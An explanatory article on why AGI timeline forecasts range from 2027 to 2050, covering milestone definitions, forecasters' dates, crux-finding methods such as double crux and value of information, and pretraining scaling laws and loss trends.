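# Why Forecasters Disagree About When AGI Will Arrive

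## Who disagrees, and by how much

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive. As of December 2026, some expect it, or something close to it, in 2027. Others say around 2040, and the median expert on one large panel says 2050. They mostly read the same papers and use the same AI models.

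A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a "timeline". A full timeline is a probability distribution over years, giving the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, by 2030, and so on, usually with some probability left for "not this century". In conversation people mostly quote the median, the year by which they give even odds of AGI having arrived. The median leaves out how widely the probability is spread. The distributions tend to have a long right tail, because AGI can't arrive in the past but can arrive very late, so two people whose medians are ten years apart may still agree about much of the range. Short-timeline forecasters are those whose median falls within about five years of late 2026. Long-timeline forecasters are those whose median is a decade or more away.

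### Three milestones

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people dating different events, and three events in particular get mixed up.

One milestone is AI that can replace the best AI researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls this a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone covers only one occupation, so an AI could reach it and still be a poor lawyer.

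Another milestone is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, which is roughly what most people mean by AGI. Definitions vary most for this milestone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses a standard close to full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only the physics of 1911 has to derive general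 relativity. The AI Futures Project's version is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most exact definition of AGI. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions). Under its definition, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than the year it first appears.

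Forecasters also disagree about when AI will transform the economy, or the physical world more broadly. Ajeya Cotra, who has written about AI timelines for years, argued on Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that many people now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take very long to change much outside the computer. Cotra focuses on physical technology such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI automated all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. On the fastest view, AI improves itself for some months and then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the "slow" view, machines must first take over the physical side of making AI as well, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risks from AI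 expect a modest speed-up, or none.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Two of the dates below come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Legg's forecast, the oldest in the table, comes from a December 2025 interview that The Decoder reported.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
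|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | December 2025 |
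| Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years | 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | A majority agrees that AGI, as the panel defines it, exists | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts on the panel | The same | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

Kokotajlo is less confident than the date alone suggests. In the conversation, he called it "slightly more likely than not" that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and allowed that it might take until 2028 or 2029.

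The early forecasts in the table have also moved a lot within the year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave just even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the November update, every author had moved to 2027, mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. Because this shift of about a year rests mainly on one estimate, another could reverse it.

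The late forecasts have a different weakness, their track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have done this in September 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The record is therefore a decent reason to move the panel's dates for raw ability earlier, but a much weaker reason to move any date that depends on AI doing whole jobs.

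### How much of the gap is definition

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is 23 years earlier than the experts' date of 2050. Some of that gap may exist because the forecasters are predicting different events.

Swapping the researcher milestone for the broader one explains little of the gap. The AI Futures authors give 35–65% to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so on their view the second milestone follows the first by perhaps a year. The panel sets a lower bar for performance, the 90th percentile rather than the top expert, but its other conditions (commercial release, the cost limit, a majority of panelists agreeing that it has happened) make its milestone harder to meet and could plausibly add a few years. Legg puts three to six years between minimal and full AGI, which suggests how far a change of definition can move one forecaster's date. A generous allowance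 of six years for definition, plus one or two because the panel answered half a year earlier, accounts for about eight of the 23 years.

A correction in the opposite direction cancels most of that. The panel's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Under that condition, the experts put 25% on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which is around 2057 by linear interpolation. The same arithmetic gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions. The gap between them and 35–65% before 2028 is a real disagreement about the world, and fifteen years looks like a low estimate of its size.

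The thirteen-year gap between Kokotajlo's date of 2027 and Erdil's of 2040 partly reflects different milestones, since "full automation" might mean all remote work or all work. They disagree much less than those dates suggest on a question they both answered. Erdil gives around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Medians exaggerate differences of this sort. If a forecaster thinks AGI will come either very soon or much later, a 51% chance of "very soon" puts the median in the next few years, while a 45% chance can make it a decade or more later.

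### What makes a question a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change a person's forecast, or would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Many important questions wouldn't narrow the gap. For example, almost everyone would expect a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to delay AGI. But if two forecasters give the war the same probability and expect the same delay from it, the war doesn't explain why their forecasts differ.

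Erdil traces the main difference with Kokotajlo to a single question, which is whether there will be a "software-only singularity". In this scenario AI systems make AI research much more efficient on a roughly fixed pool of chips, the better AI that results does the same again, and the loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Erdil gives this 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both would put 95% on AI outclassing every human expert before 2029 if the loop gets going, and 5% if it doesn't. With 15% on the loop, the overall chance is

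0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19,

and with 55% on the loop it is

0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.55.

Those are close to the figures the two actually give, so this one question could account for nearly all of their disagreement about 2029. If they learned the answer, they would agree on either 95% or 5%. Most candidate cruxes would not resolve a disagreement so fully, so researchers have quantified how useful each one is. Value of information measures how much an answer should reduce one person's uncertainty, and value of discrimination measures how much it should shrink a disagreement.

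### Where the views part

Getting from today's models to the milestones takes several steps, and long-timeline forecasters do not all doubt the same one.

For AGI to arrive soon, more computing power has to keep making models more capable. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 it will be possible to train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That is about as large as the jump from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. But a trillion-dollar cluster of chips is probably near the most the US economy could sustain, so many people expect AGI either before about 2030 or much later, with the chance per year falling once compute growth slows.

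The camps disagree less than one might expect about how soon AI will match human experts on benchmarks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. Yet in 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three *AI 2027* authors predicted that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

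Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what benchmark scores mean. They think that a model could fix software bugs at a superhuman rate on a benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but treats it as smaller. The panel's answers also show this gap. The median expert expects AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030, but expects AGI to take another twenty years after that. Someone who holds both views can accept almost any near-term benchmark result without changing their AGI date much.

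One thing that might take those twenty years is getting AI to learn on the job, as a new employee does when they pick up how a particular office works and stop repeating mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a model that writes perfectly good emails but is asked to follow up with a colleague on an earlier discussion it knows nothing about. Narayanan connects this kind of learning to timelines in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with Cotra. Applications such as self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to meet failures in real conditions to improve. Cotra and Narayanan give two reasons this limits the speed of progress. Developers must wait for the data to come in, and people may be reluctant to act as guinea pigs in the meantime. If AI could learn a new task from a handful of examples, as people often do, much of that waiting would go away.

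Automated research differs from the other steps in the chain because it could fix problems in them. Kokotajlo expects limitations like current systems' need for so much data to "melt away" once AI does the research and progress accelerates. A forecaster who accepts this can agree with the sceptics about nearly all of today's models' shortcomings and still predict AGI in 2027, so evidence of those shortcomings persuades short-timeline forecasters less than their opponents expect. Those who reject it point to inputs that faster thinking doesn't supply. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a finding that the largest past algorithmic advances needed big increases in hardware to develop and test, while Kapoor and Narayanan see real-world data as the scarce input.

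Adoption comes last, and most forecasters think it affects only the economic milestone, because a lab could have AGI in a data centre while offices work as they did before. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which developers cannot build in a lab and can reach only through repeated feedback from real use. If they are right, slow adoption delays AGI itself, and the second and third milestones are much closer together than the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts.

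## How to measure whether a question is a crux

Compute, benchmarks, learning on the job, automated research and adoption all bear on when AGI arrives, and forecasters could argue about any of them for years. It helps to know beforehand which argument could change someone's forecast. Two people can find out informally through double crux, or numerically by each giving three probabilities.

### Double crux

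In 2016, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops, published an account of a method called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, such that each would change their mind about the first if they turned out to be wrong about the second. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether middle schools should require uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, the other thinks this is nonsense, and each would switch sides if they turned out to be wrong about that.

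To find a shared crux, the two people first define their terms, with numbers if possible. Sabien's *Double Crux* retells the story of a team of CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. "AGI soon" is at least as ambiguous. Each person then lists their own cruxes separately, and they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, they imagine learning the answer, first one way and then the other, and check whether their conclusions would change. If the crux is too vague to check, they repeat the process on that crux to look for a deeper one. Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody knows yet whether the "if" part is true.

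A short-timeline and a long-timeline forecaster might trace their disagreement to whether AI will be able to learn new jobs on site by 2027. That would be progress, because this question is much narrower than "When will AGI arrive?" and people can check the answer in a year.

There isn't much evidence that the technique works, and Sabien concedes that it "has yet to receive formal study". One reader of Sabien's text also complained that the technique leads people to look for cruxes only among their existing beliefs. The reader had argued with several practitioners over a question much like whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. Nobody in the discussion knew the field, but they searched their own beliefs for cruxes when they could have consulted a textbook.

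For timelines, the bigger problem is that the conditions are all-or-nothing. A forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2030 would fall from 60% to 40% counts as changing sides, but one whose probability would fall from 95% to 55% does not, even though the second shift is twice as large. CFAR allows for people who have about eight cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, and most AGI forecasts are probably closer to that than to the uniforms case. No single question would reverse them, but some questions would shift them much more than others.

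### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the panel with the 2047 and 2050 medians, uses a measure that handles partial shifts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls it value of information (VOI).

Let U be the main question, say "AGI by 2030", and let c be the candidate crux. The forecaster states P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), which is the probability of U if c turns out true. The probability of U if c turns out false, P(U|¬c), then follows, because the two cases have to average out to the present forecast:

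P(U) = P(c)·P(U|c) + P(¬c)·P(U|¬c).

The value of information is

VOI = P(c)·KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(¬c)·KL(P(U|¬c)‖P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no question with new probability p and old probability q, it is

KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

VOI can be read as an expected gain in forecasting score. Under log scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. KL(p‖q) is how much better they would expect to score by using p instead of q, if p is the right probability. VOI averages that gain over the two possible answers, weighting each by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low VOI. So does an event that almost certainly will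 happen, because the forecast already takes it into account.

The most informative question possible is U itself. Its VOI is the entropy of U,

H(U) = −P(U)·log P(U) − (1−P(U))·log(1−P(U)),

which measures how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 bit for someone at 50%, about 0.61 bits at 15%, and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

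The percentage matters because people who are nearly certain can't expect their forecasts to change much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that someone who puts an event at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their present forecast would then have to be higher than 0.1%. In raw VOI, such a person would look closed-minded next to someone at 50%, when the arithmetic leaves them less room to update.

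### Two forecasters, two questions

In a hypothetical example, forecaster A gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 60%, and forecaster B gives it 15%. One possible crux is whether AI will be able to learn new jobs on site by 2027. Another is whether AI will beat a well-known benchmark that both forecasters expect it to beat.

| Question | Forecaster | Chance of "yes" | AGI by 2030 if "yes" | AGI by 2030 if "no" | VOI, share of maximum |
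|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns new jobs on site by 2027 | A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 13% |
| AI learns new jobs on site by 2027 | B | 20% | 47% | 7% | 19% |
| AI beats the benchmark | A | 95% | 61% | 41% | 0.6% |
| AI beats the benchmark | B | 90% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

For A, a "yes" to the first question is worth KL(0.80‖0.60) ≈ 0.132 bits and a "no" is worth KL(0.40‖0.60) ≈ 0.117 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the VOI is about 0.125 bits, or 13% of A's maximum of 0.971 bits. For B, a "yes" would be worth much more, 0.413 bits, because it would triple B's forecast. A "no" would be worth only 0.044 bits. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.118 bits, or 19% of B's maximum of 0.610 bits.

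A question that moves A by 20 points whatever the answer scores only 13% because a question has to come close to settling U to score above half. The software-only singularity question scores above half in the earlier illustration, where Kokotajlo and Erdil would both go to 95% or 5% on learning whether the loop gets going. The answer would remove about 71% of Kokotajlo's uncertainty and 59% of Erdil's.

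The benchmark is nearly worthless to both A and B. A would drop from 60% to 41% if AI failed to beat it, but A thinks there is only a 5% chance of that. In the other 95% of cases, A rises only to 61%. A lot of public argument about AI progress is over results like this one, which would have been informative if they had gone the other way.

### Value of discrimination

VOI is about one person. Two people could both learn a lot from the same answer and still end up as far apart as they started, so the same researchers have a second measure for the disagreement itself, value of discrimination, or VOD:

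VOD = D(now) − [P(c)·D(if c) + P(¬c)·D(if ¬c)].

D measures the disagreement between forecasters A and B. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as the log score A would gain by switching to B's view if B is right, plus the log score B would gain by switching to A's view if A is right. This is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and it equals the difference between the forecasters' probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds.

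A and B don't agree on P(c), so the formula needs a compromise. It takes the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds on AI learning jobs on site are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root of 1 × 0.25 is 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 2, so the pooled probability is one third. (Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities directly would be simpler, but then the pooled chances of "yes" and "no" wouldn't add up to one.)

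In bits, A and B's disagreement is now about 1.39. It would fall to 0.72 if AI learns new jobs on site, and to 1.04 if it doesn't. The expected disagreement is

⅓ × 0.72 + ⅔ × 1.04 ≈ 0.93,

so the question removes about 0.46 bits, or 33% of the disagreement.

If the answer to the question is yes, both forecasts rise, A's to 80% and B's to 47%. If it is no, both fall, A's to 40% and B's to 7%. A and B don't meet in the middle, but the gap between them shrinks from 45 percentage points to 33 either way, a cut of 27%. This is because a yes raises B's forecast more than A's, and a no lowers A's more than B's. The log measure gives a larger cut because it also counts the change in the odds.

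A question can strongly affect two people's forecasts and still explain only a small part of their disagreement. A and B differ by 30 points on how likely AI is to learn new jobs on site, and a yes rather than a no raises each of their forecasts by 40 points (from 40 to 80 for A, from 7 to 47 for B). Their disagreement about this question therefore accounts for 0.3 × 40 = 12 points of their original 45-point gap, or about a quarter. The remaining 33 points come from disagreement about what else AGI needs. B thinks that even an AI that can learn a job on site has slightly less than even odds of leading to AGI by 2030, perhaps because B also doubts that compute will keep growing, or that AI will speed up its own development. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Erdil in the earlier illustration agree completely about what follows from either answer, so the answer removes all of their disagreement.

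Real cruxes have scored far lower than this invented one. In a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where people who disagreed looked for cruxes together, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the best one would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. The benchmark in the example would remove about 2% of the disagreement between A and B, though if AI beats it, as they both expect, they would end up very slightly further apart.

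### Convergent and divergent cruxes

When VOD is positive, the two people expect to disagree less once they have the answer, and the question is a convergent crux. When it is negative, they expect to disagree more, and the question is a divergent crux.

Divergent cruxes are easy to produce. Suppose the question is whether several prominent researchers at AI companies will push back their AGI dates by 2028. A trusts these researchers, gives this a 20% chance, and would drop from 60% to 40% if it happened. If they keep their dates, A would rise to 65%. B gives it a 5% chance and would stay at 15% either way, because B never put much weight on these researchers' dates. For A, this question scores about 3% of the maximum, which is better than the benchmark question. But A and B both think the researchers will probably keep their dates, which would widen the gap between A and B from 45 points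 to 50. On the log measure, they should expect to disagree about 13% more than they do now.

So an answer that one side finds persuasive can make the dispute worse, and tends to when the two sides trust different people. A still learns something from the question, but it is a poor choice for A and B to investigate together if they hope to agree.

Rosenberg and colleagues also compute how much one side expects the other to learn, by combining one side's P(c) with the other side's shifts. A assigns a much higher probability than B to AI learning new jobs on site, so A expects B to be surprised. A expects the answer to remove 37% of B's uncertainty, while B expects it to remove 19%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a large mismatch like this is an opportunity for a bet.

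### The conditional trees study

All of this assumes someone has thought of a good candidate question, which is probably the harder part. McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviewing experts is a good way to find such questions.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot, usually one event for each of three dates before 2100. These events form a "conditional tree", a chain of events that each raise or lower the chance of the final outcome. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They then turned the events into 75 forecasting questions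 with exact rules for deciding the answer.

Eight superforecasters rated the 75 questions, first spending about a minute on a forecast for each, and later around 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison, nine scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

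The best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a weak response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best platform question scored 0.28%. "Nine times as informative" therefore means that a typical good question removed a few per cent of the raters' uncertainty, while a popular one removed less than 1%.

The comparison favoured the interviews somewhat. The interviewees were trying to come up with informative questions, while people on forecasting platforms mostly pick questions that interest them. Most of the interview questions in the final set had also passed a filter based on snap forecasts by the same eight raters, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. But the filter was poor, since it rejected the question about large-scale deaths, which ranked first after the researchers added it back. The true ratio could well be smaller than nine,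 but it would be surprising if the advantage disappeared altogether.

The individual scores deserve much less trust than the overall comparison. With only eight raters, one person's strong opinion can push a question to the top, and McCaslin and colleagues say this helped at least one of their highest-scoring questions. Every question had at least one rater who found it uninformative or nearly so. A separate group of experts rated some of the questions, but only four to six answered each one. These experts would be more worried about extinction if AI systems had shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts or elections. In the 2023 collaboration, a group that overlapped heavily with them would be less worried if AI had killed large numbers of people, mostly because they expected society to react. When a reader asked about the result, the Forecasting Research Institute replied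 that the two events are different and the samples tiny, and that it would be wary of reading much into any one number.

Many people also find it hard to give consistent conditional probabilities. Suppose B had said 80% instead of 47% for AGI by 2030 if AI learns new jobs on site. With a 20% chance of that happening, this route alone would give AGI a 16% chance, but B's total is only 15%, so P(U|¬c) would have to be negative. The researchers checked the survey for answers like this, asked people to revise them, and followed up by hand where the revised answers still didn't fit. Even when the numbers are consistent, P(U|¬c) is often calculated from the other three, so a careless estimate of P(U|c) distorts both halves of the VOI.

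Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, is more tolerant of inconsistency. Someone might start at 10% on U, think through a crux, and find that their conditional forecasts imply 13%. Molly treats the three-point shift as useful information, because thinking about the crux has changed the person's mind. This seems right for someone working out what they believe, but it is riskier when ranking questions, since confusion about a badly worded question would also produce a high score.

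The study also took a lot of labour, with more than 20 interviews, 75 carefully worded questions and many hours of forecasting. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and using language models for some of the work. Molly describes a very small test of the second idea, at a forecasting event in 2023. Half the room wrote cruxes for hard long-range questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them without knowing who had written what. On average, the judges found cruxes from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than the human ones. GPT-3.5 is a very weak model by the standards of late 2026, so writing the questions may no longer be the most laborious part, though the people who disagree still have to make the forecasts.

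### Using the measures on timelines

The conditional trees study concerned extinction, so its ranking of questions is of little use for forecasting AGI dates. The Turing test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor scored 0.27%, and a question on machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. AGI forecasters would presumably learn a great deal from the parity question, since it is nearly the question they are trying to answer.

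In some ways the method suits AGI timelines better than extinction. The raters all put extinction below 1%, and most people have little feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.2%. Probabilities for AGI by 2030 are mostly in a range that is easier to judge. We will also learn many of the answers within a few years.

But "AGI by 2030" covers only one date on a forecaster's timeline. Whether a trillion-dollar data centre gets built might matter a lot for AGI by 2032 and hardly at all for AGI by 2060. KL divergence can also measure how much an answer changes a forecaster's whole probability distribution over arrival dates. Forecasters would then have to state a full distribution for each possible answer, which would be hard because they already struggle to give three numbers.

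The more closely a crux resembles U, the better it scores. "AGI by 2029" would get an excellent VOI as a crux for "AGI by 2030" but wouldn't explain why forecasters disagree. Molly's rule excludes cruxes that share measurement criteria with U. This removes the obvious cases, but learning new jobs on site is arguably part of what AGI means, so some of that question's 13% and 19% may reflect this overlap in definition. Scores for different questions also can't simply be added together, because the answers may be related. If AI that learns on the job would also do well at messy real work, a forecaster who has learned one answer has already learned much of the other. To deal with this, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions, which is about as many as a forecaster could reasonably be asked to consider.

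Forecasters can interpret the same conditional question differently. If they are asked how likely AGI is by 2030 if Congress passes a strict AI law in 2027, one might consider only the delay that the law would cause. Another might reason that Congress would pass such a law only if AI had become alarmingly capable, and move their date earlier. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of their participants reasoned in the second way, about what the event would reveal. Forecasters can also picture different events when they read the same words. On reading "AI learns new jobs on site", A may imagine a system that becomes a competent accountant in a week, while B imagines one that technically passes some test. Their conditional forecasts then differ partly because they are answering different questions, and some of the remaining 33-point gap might disappear if they compared what they had imagined.

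Molly thinks this sort of mismatch often arises because people build their views from different basic concepts. One forecaster may treat memory, reliability and learning on the job as a single thing, "being able to do real work", and find three questions about them redundant, while another may see three separate obstacles. Molly suggests having people draw their own trees and then forecast on each other's, to see whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each question matters, or which questions belong in the tree.

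Finally, every P(U|c) is a person's prediction of their own future opinion. Sabien admits that people sometimes check a crux and find that their belief doesn't change. B says they would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 47% if AI can learn new jobs on site by 2027. If that happens, B may well decide that the jobs were easy and put the chance at 25% instead.

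## What more compute and better algorithms buy

Most short timelines depend on models continuing to become more capable as computing power grows. Researchers can measure part of this improvement precisely. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and its predictions improve with compute along a smooth curve. Forecasters who accept the same curve still disagree about how much further predictions must improve to reach AGI, and about whether such improvement would lead to AGI at all.

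### A scaling law with numbers

The usual measure of prediction is loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over every token in the test text, so lower is better. At a loss of 0.91, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40%, since e^−0.91 ≈ 0.40.

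A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the resources that went into training. In 2020, as the software podcast CoRecursive recounts, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For compute alone, a common form is

L(C) = E + k·C^(−α).

C is compute, and E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible error. Researchers estimate k and α from many smaller training runs.

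As a made-up example, suppose E is 0.5, α is 0.15 and today's model has a loss of 0.9. Halving the reducible error, from 0.4 to 0.2, then takes 2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100 times the compute.

| Compute, relative to today | Reducible error | Loss | Gain from the last hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

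Each halving of the loss takes the same multiple of compute, but lowers the loss by half as much as the one before. A hundredfold increase is also a familiar step in the industry. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's account of that model, mentions a company convention that each whole GPT number stood for one.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Forecasters with short timelines argue that each large increase in compute and algorithmic efficiency has brought abilities that previous models lacked, so a few more should bring the rest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives a reason to expect this. He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. For instance, understanding a proof helps a great deal in predicting its last line.

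Long-timeline forecasters can accept the formula but doubt that loss tracks the abilities that matter. Loss is an average over all tokens, and difficult thinking affects only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 in a body of code depends on noticing a subtle bug, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 50%. That improvement would be very useful to a programmer, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.0004. A model could lower its loss far more by getting slightly better at common phrases. The missing abilities might therefore require many orders of magnitude more compute, or new ideas.

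Nobody has a good formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* (2025) notes that most research on scaling predicts either loss or multiple-choice scores, and that there is much less on tasks like writing books or doing original research. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So neither short-timeline nor long-timeline forecasters can show whether the next hundredfold increase will be enough.

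### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models that have only been pretrained) on held-out data from the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model would typically give the right token a probability of about 50%.

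In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and under five months at the later one. The factor depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

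Scaling laws do not predict this. If compute grows by the same multiple every year and nothing else changes, loss should fall by a little less each year. One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026. In this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once, and it had plenty of unused compute for larger runs.

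The slow stretch does look at least as odd as the fast one. Under the made-up law above, a fall of 0.022 a year from 0.9 corresponds to only about 1.5 times more compute a year, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. Most estimates of algorithmic progress alone are at least twice that. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's curve fits gw's account too. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

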